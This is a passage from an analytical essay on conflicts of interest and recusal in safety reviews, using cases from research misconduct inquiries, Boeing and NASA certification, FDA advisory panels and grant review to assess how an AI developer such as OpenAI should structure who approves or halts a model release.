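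The committee left the scientific work to others. It hired Mark Filip, a former federal judge, to run the review, and five prominent scientists from outside Stanford examined 12 papers. They reported in July 2023 that Tessier-Lavigne had not falsified data himself or known at the time that others were doing so. But they also found that people in his laboratories had apparently manipulated data in several papers, and that he had failed to correct mistakes decisively when colleagues raised them. He announced his resignation as president, remained on the faculty, and said he would retract three papers and correct two more.

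The panel's verdict fell between full acquittal and proof of fraud, and because it was published in detail, the trustees could not easily have softened it. That is an advantage over the Karolinska procedure, where one man could replace the investigator's reading with his own. But the trustees still chose the lawyers and set the terms of the review. The student newspaper reported that some potential witnesses refused to take part because they were not promised anonymity, so the panel may have missed evidence.

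### Sweden's national board

Sweden went further and stopped letting universities decide misconduct cases. Before 2020 each university investigated its own researchers. It could ask the national expert group for an opinion but did not have to. The Karolinska Institute handled six complaints about Macchiarini without asking for one before the scandal broke. In 2017 a government inquiry proposed a national body because universities treated similar cases differently and outsiders had reason to doubt that they judged their own staff impartially.

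The National Board for Assessment of Research Misconduct opened in January 2020. A university that suspects fabrication, falsification or plagiarism must hand the case to the board, which has a legally trained chair and members from several research fields. The university still handles lesser breaches of good practice, and it decides whether to discipline or dismiss a researcher whom the board finds guilty.

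Two of the board's decisions concern Macchiarini. In September 2023 it found three scientists guilty of misconduct over a 2014 article in The Lancet, a medical journal, about a patient who had received a donated windpipe in Barcelona. The board's decision (Nämnden för prövning av oredlighet i forskning, 2023) records allegations that the article left out a stent (a tube to hold the airway open) that doctors inserted within four months of the operation, and that three figures did not show what they were supposed to. The accused had several chances to respond and did not take them. Two weeks later the board found misconduct in a 2012 paper of Macchiarini's. The Lancet retracted its article that October, and the other journal retracted the 2012 paper in January.

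These results show that the board can reach findings that journals act on. They provide little evidence on whether it judges better than universities did, because Macchiarini's reputation had collapsed long before 2023. An appeal court had also sentenced him to prison that June for aggravated assault on his three Stockholm patients. A fairer test would be how the board treats an admired scientist whose university still wants to defend him.

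### What a local inquiry does better

Moving a case outside the university makes evidence harder to get. The university holds the laboratory notebooks and email and employs most of the witnesses, and its staff know who did what. An outside investigator depends on its cooperation, and Hamsten's main reason for rejecting Gerdin's report was that Gerdin had lacked some documents. Local staff can also secure evidence on the day an allegation arrives.

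Outside review can also be slow. Gerdin, working alone, reported about six months after his appointment. The national expert group took about 19 months to review the six articles on human patients, and the university took eight more months to decide. Some of the delay was due to the number of authors, but a similar delay would be a serious problem in a release decision like the one on Astra, which took weeks.

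Expertise does not clearly favour either internal or external investigators. A university may employ the only people who understand a new technique, but they are often the accused scientist's collaborators. Stanford avoided this problem by recruiting specialists from elsewhere, which is possible in neuroscience. It would be harder for an unreleased AI model that only its developer's staff have studied.

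An outside decider can also have a conflict. According to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, Harriet Wallberg-Henriksson, the vice-chancellor who recruited Macchiarini, later became the national official in charge of Sweden's public universities, and the government dismissed her in 2016 after the inquiry's report. While she held that post, a complaint to the regulator about the university's handling of the case would have gone to an office led by one of Macchiarini's original supporters.

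Under the American rule, research institutions investigate their own cases and a federal office reviews their findings, while Sweden moved the judgement outside the institution. An AI developer could combine the two by having its own staff gather evidence under fixed deadlines and having people outside the company reach the verdict.

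## When the remaining reviewers work for the executive who stepped aside

A developer that relies on its own staff to gather evidence has to consider who those staff work for. If the research director who led a model's training steps aside from its safety review, the remaining testers may still report to her. She may decide their promotions, approve their computing budget and choose who keeps a job in the next reorganisation. They know she wants the model released, and that can affect them even though she no longer takes part in the review.

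Aerospace has the best evidence on this problem, because fatal accidents led to public inquiries that obtained internal documents.

### Boeing staff who certified Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can use it in the United States. It has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to do much of the work on its behalf. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how this worked at Boeing. In a unit inside the company, engineers then called authorised representatives checked whether designs met the FAA's rules while remaining Boeing employees. The FAA was supposed to review their work, concentrating on the riskier parts, and then issue the certificate.

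The FAA meant to delegate certification of familiar, low-risk designs and keep new or safety-critical ones for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

The FAA already knew that some of the people representing it had taken Boeing's side. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, it required Boeing to agree that the two most senior officials in Boeing's unit "will not advocate" for the company, but they remained Boeing employees.

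That November, Boeing surveyed the unit's members, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House Transportation Committee. More than 520 people took part. Of the representatives who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those had perceived it more than once. In their comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion over their dual role, since they could also serve as Boeing's own technical experts. In 2019, when members of Congress asked about the 39%, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, emphasised that 97% understood how to report pressure, but an engineer can understand the procedure and still not want to use it against her own manager.

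The survey recorded perceptions, and some of the incidents may have happened before the settlement. It also doesn't show how many representatives gave in. But Boeing ran the survey itself, so it is hard to dismiss as the work of a hostile outsider.

The committee concluded that the representatives could not act independently of Boeing when they certified the MAX. In several cases they raised a safety problem within the company but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. The committee attributed the two MAX crashes to design flaws, wrong assumptions about pilots, management failures and weak oversight. Nobody can say how much the reviewers' dependence on their employer contributed to the crashes.

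### A new reporting line with the old pay

Complaints of pressure continued after the crashes. In June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible pressure on the unit's members, according to Claims Journal (2020). The *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* of 2020 then required the FAA to convene an expert panel, which conducted more than 250 interviews and reported in February 2024.

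By then Boeing had separated the management of the unit, which had more than 1,000 members, from its design engineers and business divisions. It had also appointed an ombudsperson to advise members. In the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the panel judged that the restructuring had left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation, but it identified several that remained:

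- Managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings used for furloughs, or temporary layoffs.
- Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones.
- An engineer's company supervisor, who had authority over her pay and career, also helped to assess her work for the FAA.
- Some members said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not requested.

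The panel could not tell how common such retaliation was. It asked Boeing for measurements of whether the reforms were working, and Boeing provided none.

SPEEA (2024), a union that represents Boeing engineers, describes a complaint of retaliation against engineers who did this work. Boeing reported the complaint to the FAA, as required, but decided that the events were not legally interference or retaliation and closed the case. It then refused to show the union its report. The union was also appealing an engineer's negative performance review. This is only the union's account, but it describes Boeing judging a complaint about itself.

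In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations and said it was tracking each one.

An AI developer could easily make the same mistake as Boeing. If it moved its testers into a separate safety department but still asked the research director to comment on their promotions, the move would give them little protection.

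### NASA safety staff paid by the programme they checked

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gave NASA's organisation as much of the blame as the foam.

The shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, costs and safety, and could waive its own technical requirements. Safety staff belonged to NASA's space centres, but each programme "bought" their services, so a programme's budget affected how much checking it received. The investigators wrote that programmes sustained "the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". One official represented a space centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at once, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities before each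 launch.

NASA had received warnings about this for years. After the 1986 Challenger shuttle explosion, a presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office at its headquarters but did not give it that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on programmes and centres for money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that safety offices at the centres got most of their funds from the activities they oversaw, but NASA still did not centralise the funding.

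The Columbia Accident Investigation Board proposed an independent technical authority for the shuttle. It would set technical standards that nobody else could waive, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own budget and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, said in an article by Warwick for FlightGlobal. The proposal went further than recusal because it would have permanently taken these decisions away from programme managers.

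In its plan for applying the board's findings throughout the agency, NASA (2004) said it had formed an Engineering and Safety Center, which recruits specialists from across the country for independent tests and reviews. NASA's management rules now also separate technical authority from project management, so an engineer who disagrees with a project manager can appeal through a different chain of command.

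These changes did not stop pressure from affecting safety decisions. In June 2024, several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. A NASA-appointed team later found that the agency's desire to have two companies able to carry crews had at times overridden technical concerns about the capsule, according to Aerospace America, an industry magazine. NASA (2026) put the flight in its most serious class of mishap, although nobody was hurt and the crew regained control before docking. The agency's head, Jared Isaacman, said NASA should have used that classification from the start and blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing in the program and flights on track, according to ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026).

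This delay affected who was in charge. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports that declaring a mishap would have given NASA's safety office responsibility for the investigation. Without a declaration, it was unclear for too long who was responsible for the risk and who could make decisions. A safety office has little power if others can decide when its authority begins. Reviewers at an AI developer should therefore be able to open a review without waiting for the model's builders to report a problem.

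Starliner also showed a limit of separate funding. The pressure came from a goal of the whole agency, and moving reviewers out of one programme does not protect them from that. NASA did choose caution in the end, bringing the capsule back empty and returning the astronauts on another company's spacecraft.

### What protects a reviewer

Protecting reviewers' independence starts with how they are appointed. The House Transportation Committee cites a warning by government auditors that the delegation scheme had greatly reduced the FAA's role in approving the people who acted on its behalf. An executive who chooses her own reviewers can pick agreeable people and never need to pressure them, so a survey about pressure would not detect the problem. At an AI developer, independent directors could appoint the reviewers. This would be especially useful for a body such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group,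 whose members are staff.

Reviewers also need pay and resources that the executive doesn't control. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers assessing the foam strike asked for images of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that might have shown it. AI testers would be in a similar position if a model's champion could limit their computing power or their access to the model. The board should approve the testers' budget, and the testers' bonuses should not depend on a launch. Paying executives to care about safety is a weak substitute if the reward is small. The FAA panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of Boeing executives' annual bonus for 2022.

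A fixed term makes it harder to remove a reviewer who causes trouble. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board admired Naval Reactors, the US government's nuclear propulsion programme for warships, whose director serves for at least eight years. An AI reviewer may not need that long, but her term should cover several models, and the executive should have no say in renewing it. Only the developer's board should be able to dismiss her early, and it should have to give reasons. The same protection should apply to layoffs, because Boeing's furlough rankings let managers punish someone without formally dismissing her. The developer should also settle in advance what job she will have afterwards, because she may be reluctant to challenge the executive if she expects to return to the research division the executive runs.

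Finally, reviewers need a direct line to the board of directors. During Columbia's flight, engineers exchanged worried emails about the foam strike, but these never reached the managers in charge of the mission. But a direct line helps only if the directors respond. Ed Pierson, a former manager at Boeing's 737 factory, warned executives, and eventually the board, about exhausted workers and schedule pressure. The House Transportation Committee found that neither the executives nor the board did enough, although it had no evidence that the factory's problems contributed to the 737 MAX crashes.

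Senior officials can also overrule reviewers without speaking to them. The FAA panel heard of cases in which Boeing reached agreements with FAA managers that overrode decisions by the unit's members and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting either group. A developer's board should hear from the reviewers before it rejects their advice.

### Whether distance makes reviewers worse

The main argument against this separation is that reviewers who work far from a project stop understanding it. They may hear about problems late and raise objections that the builders could have answered quickly. A tester who sits with the team that trained a model will know things that are not in any report.

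Both inquiries provide some support for this argument. The FAA panel found that members of Boeing's unit who worked outside Washington state felt isolated and had little organised mentoring. Some engineers hesitated to discuss whether a design met the rules, and some thought others might see a heated discussion as interference. The panel suspected that a lack of open discussion during design was hampering the engineering. Rules meant to protect reviewers had apparently made some useful conversations harder.

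The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA engineers who worried about the foam that hit the shuttle were cut off from decisions by "distance and rank". In meetings, safety staff usually faced people with more information and better ways to analyse it. Boeing, a shuttle contractor, had recently moved some of its analysis from California to Houston. The less experienced Houston engineers assessed the strike with a computer model designed for much smaller debris, and nobody asked the California team for help.

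Columbia's safety staff were not independent of the shuttle programme. They depended on it for money, yet they still lacked the information they needed. The investigators also warned that quality inspectors placed inside the shuttle's processing division could become too "familiar" with the work they checked.

The board's favoured examples combined independence with detailed knowledge. Naval Reactors regularly moved senior headquarters staff into field jobs to keep them familiar with the work. The Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation that checks rockets for the US Air Force, had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. Its staff followed each launch vehicle from its design requirements until after the flight, free of cost and schedule pressure. Launches that it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The rockets and their owners'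 budgets may also have differed, so independent checking may not explain the whole gap.

Reviewers need a lot of time and access to acquire this kind of knowledge. An AI developer would have to let them follow a model from early training, run their own tests and question its builders whenever they liked. It could also recruit experienced model builders as reviewers for a few years at a time, provided they did not review models they had worked on. A small developer that may not be able to spare such people could instead leave its testers on the project and have someone outside the executive's division set their pay.

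## Whether stepping aside changes decisions, and what expertise it costs

Recusal removes a well-informed person from a decision, and protecting the reviewers who remain takes time and money. An AI developer would therefore want to know first whether decisions change when people with a conflict of interest step aside. The best evidence comes from the US drug regulator, the FDA, which asks panels of outside experts whether to approve new drugs. Panel members declare their financial ties and vote on the record, so researchers can compare how members with and without ties voted on the same drug.

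### Drug panels without their conflicted members

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, analysed the 221 meetings these panels held from 2001 to 2004. At least one voter had a declared conflict at 73% of the meetings, but panel members stepped aside in only about 1% of their appearances.

The researchers had usable yes-or-no votes on a particular drug from 76 panel meetings. When they recounted the votes without the members who had conflicts of interest, no result switched between yes and no. The margin moved against the drug at 31 meetings, moved in its favour at 8 and stayed the same at 4.

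Some of the shift that looks like bias in those 31 meetings is simple arithmetic. When most of a panel supports a drug, removing a few members will usually take away more yes votes than no votes, even if those members are unbiased. Individual votes are more informative. Members with any tie to an affected company were 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug (plausible range 3% to 17%). Oddly, the link was clearest for members with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker. Ties to the maker had no clear effect, but only 11 meetings could provide evidence on that. Lurie and colleagues suggest that members with a tie to any drug company may view the industry more favourably in general, or that the FDA had already screened out those with the most serious ties to the maker.

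Recounting the votes without the conflicted members also simulates only their abstention. If they had left the room, their colleagues would not have heard them speak and might have voted differently. Lurie and colleagues partly addressed this by checking whether panels with a larger share of conflicted members supported drugs more often. They found no relationship, though the sample was small.

The result was different at a 2005 meeting, just after the study period, where a panel considered the risks of three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Experts who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for the other experts. Without the paid consultants, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

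*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a much larger sample, 15,739 votes by 1,379 members from 1997 to 2011. Pham-Kanter separated members with ties only to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, from members who also had ties to its competitors. Her results are odds ratios, which compare each group's odds of voting for the sponsor with those of members without ties. The last column of the table converts them into percentages, assuming that a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor.

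| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Only to the sponsor | 1.49 | 60% |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| Advisory board member, only for the sponsor | 4.97 | 83% |

*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014) found that members who owned part of the sponsor, or gave paid talks only for that sponsor, tended to vote more favourably. Members who received fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no financial ties.

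The executive who championed an AI model has an exclusive tie, since she works for one developer and has staked her reputation on one of its products. But the study doesn't prove that exclusive ties change people's minds. A company may invite doctors onto its advisory board because they already think well of its drugs. In that case, doctors with exclusive ties would still be likely to vote yes, so recusal could change the outcome, but ending the payments would not.

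Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand (2026), in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether members' conflicts affect their votes. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings, where those with financial ties had 3 to 6 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. These speakers choose to attend, and Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had paid for a speaker's flight, so the difference probably reflects who attends more than how money changes their opinions. Reviewers still have reason to treat a champion's presentation with as much care as her vote.

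### What happened when Congress excluded them

In 2007 Congress barred FDA panel members from meetings whose outcome could affect their financial interests, unless the agency granted a waiver, and limited the number of waivers. Cooper and Golec (2019) studied how panels voted before and after such changes in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*. They found that the average expertise of panel members fell sharply and that members became more likely to vote for approval, contrary to what the reformers intended.

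One possible explanation is that less expert members depend more on the company's own presentation and are slower to spot its weaknesses. A panel can also lose the expert it needs, as one did in 2005 when it met to consider whether a diabetes drug called muraglitazar damaged the heart. It had no cardiologist, partly because its only one had a conflict of interest, and it backed the drug.

However, the drugs that came before the panels may also have changed after 2007, and a comparison over time can't easily separate that change from the effect of the law. Cooper and Golec also found that the link between conflicts and votes depended on how a conflict was defined. Conflicted members were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition, but less likely under a broader one. Zuckerman, in *FDA Panels*, notes that an institute funded by a former drug company chief executive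 held a congressional briefing on an earlier report by Golec. That connection is relevant to readers of research on conflicts of interest, though it doesn't refute the findings.

The loss of expertise may also have been partly avoidable. In 2008 the congressional auditor, GAO, reported that the FDA and the drug industry wanted the same leading experts. But it also found that the FDA relied heavily on word of mouth to find panel members and might have done better by searching more widely. In the study by Lurie and colleagues, no more than 20% of appearances involved a conflict on 7 of the 16 panels.

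An AI developer would find it harder to search widely for substitutes, because few people outside the company know an unreleased model well. It would have to prepare substitutes while the model was in training. If it waited until the review to look for someone without a tie, it could end up with a panel like the one that considered muraglitazar.

### Disclosure as a cheaper remedy

If recusal deprives a review of expertise, a developer may prefer to let the executive who championed the model take part, as long as she discloses her tie to it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosure protects people who receive advice. In the experiment, one person advised another on the value of a jar of coins. Some advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more if the other person guessed too high.

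Disclosing the conflict could make the outcome worse. The advisers exaggerated more, and the people guessing did not discount the advice enough. The advisers felt freer to act on their incentive once they had admitted it, and they had a reason to inflate their estimates further if they expected the other person to discount them. An executive who tells the reviewers that a model is her project may likewise feel that she has been honest enough to argue for it without restraint.

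Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The burden of disclosure*, found in six further experiments that disclosure can make people trust advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because they feel obliged to satisfy the adviser's interest once they know about it. The pressure was weaker if someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or if people could decide in private or change their minds later. A review body could easily apply this by having its secretary announce the champion's tie and letting reviewers vote by written ballot after the champion has left, with a day to reconsider. The pressure may be stronger than in the experiments when the adviser is a senior executive the reviewers work with.

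Disclosure laws have had mixed results outside the laboratory. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises research on American laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. After one such law, doctors in Massachusetts prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. A federal law had little effect on average payments, but companies paid larger sums to fewer doctors. Another study found that, in states that published the payments, doctors who had accepted less than $100 received less afterwards, while those who had accepted more received more.

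Disclosure probably works best when an executive can give up the tie, because knowing she will have to declare it gives her a reason to do so. She can give up a launch bonus, but she can't undo having led the model's training. Disclosure is still necessary, because nobody can decide whether she should step aside without knowing her ties, but the experiments give little reason to think disclosure can replace recusal.

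### What close reviewers know

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) examined whether grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) favour applicants in their own area and whether they judge those applicants better. Committees of scientists score the applications, and the NIH funds them largely in order of score. The details here come from an earlier draft, Li (2013), *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, which used almost 100,000 applications.

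Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. A biased reviewer raises the chances of every related applicant, while a well-informed one raises the chances of strong applicants and lowers those of weak ones. To tell bias from expertise, Li needed a measure of quality that included rejected applications. Scientists often apply with research that is nearly finished and publish it even if the NIH turns them down, so she matched applications to later papers and counted how often other scientists cited them.

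Related reviewers might simply be citing better scientists. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting whom the same number of reviewers had cited. They differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent committee members, who had more influence than temporary ones. She found effects in both directions:

- Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as an improvement in quality of a quarter of a standard deviation.
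- The link between an application's quality and its success was more than 50% stronger when at least one permanent member worked in the applicant's area.

According to the published paper, the benefits of expertise "weakly" outweighed the harm from bias. Treating related applicants as if they were unrelated would have lowered the quality of the funded research by 2% to 3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding related reviewers at about 3%.

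This is the best available estimate of what is lost through recusal, but the reviewers in Li's study had much weaker ties to the applicants than an executive has to a model they championed. The reviewers had cited the applicants, and some may have wanted more money for their own field, but they were not scoring projects they had led. The executive would probably have both a stronger bias and more useful knowledge than those reviewers, and nobody knows which difference would be larger. A mistake about a grant also does far less damage than the release of a dangerous model.

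*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) describes a blinded experiment in which reviewers were harsher on proposals closer to their own expertise. Familiarity with a subject may make flaws easier to see when the reviewer doesn't know whose work it is, but an executive reviewing the safety of a model she championed does know, so the finding may not apply to her.

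Li's mathematical model helps explain when a committee can still use a biased expert's advice. Suppose the committee should fund an application only if its expected quality exceeds U, the value of spending the money elsewhere. An unbiased reviewer recommends only the applications that meet this standard. A related reviewer gains a private benefit, B, if the committee funds the application, so she recommends it whenever its expected quality exceeds U − B. If B is small, she recommends a few poor applications, but the committee still does better by following her advice than by ignoring it. Once B passes a certain point, she recommends so many poor applications that her advice is no longer useful, and the committee ignores it.

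The result depends on the committee being unable to check what the reviewer tells it. Reviewers of an AI model can avoid part of the problem by asking the champion for things they can verify. If she thinks an alarming score came from a faulty test, they can ask her to identify the fault and then have someone else repeat the test. Her overall opinion that the safeguards are good enough is much harder to check, and her bias matters most there. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Li called getting experts' information without their conflicts "a much harder problem" than using both together. Questioning the champion will therefore recover some of her knowledge but probably not all of it.

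Very little of this evidence shows cause and effect. The disclosure experiments do, but they did not test recusal. Li's results are causal only if, among applicants cited by the same number of reviewers, permanent members were not more likely to cite the better ones. The studies of drug panels mostly report correlations. None of these researchers assigned recusal at random, and none studied the release of an AI model. A developer therefore has to decide how much recusal is worth without knowing how often it would change a release decision.

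### Vermeule's case for tolerating some conflicts

Vermeule, who criticizes the maxim against judging one's own cause, treats impartiality as one value among several. He wants institutions to take the best precautions against self-dealing, which may not be the strictest, because strict precautions can create other risks. His examples come from public law, but each of his reasons has a counterpart in a decision about whether to release an AI model.

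Impartial judges cost money. Vermeule notes that players in local tennis tournaments often call their own lines until the final rounds, because the organisers can't afford referees for every match. This is a good reason not to require recusal from every small decision during a model's development. The release decision matters more, and a company that can afford to train an advanced model can afford to pay and brief a substitute. Delay is a more serious problem than expense, but the company can reduce it by having the substitute follow the project from the start.

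Expertise is a stronger objection, and Li's results support it. Vermeule quotes an American judge's remark that "impartiality is not gullibility". The Supreme Court adopted that remark when it held that opinions a judge forms during a case do not normally count as bias. By similar reasoning, a reviewer who has become sceptical of a model after months of reading its test results should stay, because she formed that view by reviewing it. An executive who championed the model formed her view while building and promoting it. Her expertise is a reason to question her about the model, but a weaker reason to let her decide.

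Vermeule also warns that whoever judges an institution gains power over it. When the US Constitution was being drafted, Alexander Hamilton objected to having the states pay members of Congress because "those who pay are the masters of those who are paid". The framers let Congress set its own pay. Inside a company, the head of a rival division could use a temporary veto over a model to bargain for computing power. That is a good reason to choose someone else as the substitute, but not to leave the decision with the champion.

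His argument about "energy" is harder to answer. People with a stake in an outcome work harder for it, and their efforts may benefit everyone. A champion may push a useful model through obstacles that would stop a more detached manager. But her energy is most valuable while the team is building the model, and recusing herself from the review doesn't affect that stage. By the time of the review, the company has plenty of commercial reasons to release the model and needs someone with the energy to look for faults.

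But the person who decides in the champion's place may have too little reason to approve the model. She would share the blame for a disaster and get little credit for a success, so she could keep asking for more tests. If the model would help doctors or people defending computer networks, that delay would also harm people. A deadline for her decision, with written reasons required for any extension, would limit the problem without returning the decision to the champion.

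Vermeule points out that people with a stake can undermine an impartial decider. In 2011 Arizona's governor and state senate dismissed the head of an independent commission that drew electoral districts, after the governor accused her of favouring the other party. A chief executive who can choose or dismiss the person who takes her place in a safety review has similar power. The remedy is to give that power to the board, because letting the chief executive decide the review herself would only make her influence more direct.

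### When nobody else can decide

The rule of necessity lets judges hear a case despite a conflict of interest when that conflict would disqualify every judge. The US Supreme Court has applied it to lawsuits by federal judges over cuts to their pay, because the outcome can affect every federal judge's salary.

Vermeule doubts that this is necessary. He suggests that if no unbiased court can hear a case, perhaps no court should, and the judges should have to rely on the political process like anyone else. The best defence he finds for the rule is that such lawsuits help protect courts from politicians who might cut judges' pay in retaliation for their rulings.

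A developer could try to invoke the rule by arguing that only its chief executive has the authority or knowledge to approve a release. But unlike the judges, the company created that situation and could have avoided it by naming and briefing a substitute. If it didn't, Vermeule's suggestion works better for a model than for a lawsuit, because the developer can usually delay the release until it finds someone. The case for necessity is much stronger in an emergency, such as when users discover a dangerous flaw in a released model. A champion should be free to withdraw the model or restrict access at once, because her conflict of interest favors keeping it available.

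The FDA uses a milder rule. According to GAO, it may let a panel member with a conflict take part when the need for her expertise outweighs the conflict. The value of such exceptions depends on how they are granted. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) found that the FDA had still not finalised its guidance on how to determine whether a financial conflict exists, and did not publicly explain how it makes these decisions. A developer that allowed exceptions should have someone other than the champion grant them, and should record what she knows that nobody else could supply.

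### Whether recusal lets a chief executive escape blame

A chief executive who steps aside can later say that she did not approve the release, even though she chose the strategy, set the budget and announced the product. If the model then causes serious harm, the blame falls on a substitute who had less power over the project and may have known less about it. The chief executive might even recuse herself to avoid a decision that she expects to go badly. People who object to recusal for these reasons would prefer her to make the decision and answer for it.

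Someone must be clearly responsible, and recusal can make that easier. If a company had to name a substitute and publish the substitute's reasons, outsiders would know who had approved the model and why. OpenAI's announcements about Astra did not include this information. The chief executive would still answer for everything she did before stepping aside, including the evidence she supplied and any pressure she put on the testers. If fixed criteria determined when she had to withdraw, she also couldn't choose convenient moments to do so.

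The objection also assumes that the prospect of blame makes people decide better. It may sometimes, but researchers failed to reproduce earlier findings that accountability reduces escalation of commitment. Anders Hamsten was personally responsible for the decision to clear Paolo Macchiarini, yet he did not check the surgeon's defence with the outside investigator.

The objection is much stronger if the chief executive steps aside in name only. If she still sets her substitute's salary and privately tells the substitute that the company needs the model out this quarter, she keeps much of her influence over the decision but loses most of the responsibility for it. That is worse than letting her decide openly. Where the board can't protect a substitute from this pressure, it would be better to leave the decision with the chief executive, require her to publish her reasons, and have people outside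 the company review them before release.

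## Who can approve or stop a release at OpenAI

A board can protect a chief executive's substitute only if the directors have some power over the release. At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether to release a model, but a committee of directors that Altman once belonged to can stop the release. The table shows what each body can do and how Altman is connected to it.

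| Body | Power over a release | Altman's part |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation | He or his designee appoints the members and the chair |
| Chief executive or designee | Makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk | Decides, or chooses who does |
| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Can require more safeguards, or delay or halt the release | None since September 2024 |
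| Board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company | Can reverse the decision | Member |
| Board of the for-profit company | Must consider only OpenAI's mission on safety matters | Member |

### How Altman came to leave the committee

When OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, the company had recently begun training its next major model. Altman led the committee with three other directors, Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Five other employees sat on it: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. Six of the ten members, including Altman, worked for the company. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, so Altman could help write the advice and then, as a director, help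 decide whether to follow it.

The committee reviewed OpenAI's safeguards in its first 90 days, and its recommendations included independent governance. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced the committee's new membership on 16 September. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. Altman, Taylor and the five staff members left the committee. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns.

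OpenAI said in the same announcement that the committee had already reviewed the safety of o1, a new model. The board's resolution on the committee's new powers dates from 15 September, the day before the announcement, so Altman was probably still a member during that review.

The change left the committee with less expertise. Of the four remaining members, only Kolter was an AI researcher. D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora, and Seligman had been Sony's chief lawyer. The committee still hears from OpenAI's safety staff, much as a medical ethics board questions an investigator without giving her a vote. But OpenAI also arranged for "company leadership" to brief the committee on test results for major models, and a model's champions are most likely to be among those leaders.

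### What the chief executive still controls

The SAG, the staff group that reviews each model first, depends on the chief executive. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, he or his designee appoints its members for one-year terms and can reappoint them, so a member who objects strongly to this year's model may not be reappointed to review the next one. The chief executive is also responsible for providing the resources to carry out the framework, including any extra work on safeguards that the SAG recommends.

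He can also decide without the SAG. The framework's reason is that the group should not be able to "filibuster". It is reasonable to stop an advisory group from blocking a release by never finishing its advice, but a deadline would have done that. As the rule stands, a chief executive in a hurry can approve a model before the SAG has taken a position. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, so bypassing the group would also leave the directors without a written objection from it.

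Employees provide a modest check. They may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, except for highly sensitive material, and they can report suspected breaches of the framework. An employee who learned that the chief executive had overruled the SAG could raise a concern, but it would be a complaint about the head of the company.

The SAG also recommends changes to the framework, and the chief executive decides whether to adopt them. In 2024 OpenAI said the SSC would approve its framework for launches. The committee may still do that in practice, but the published procedure doesn't include the step.

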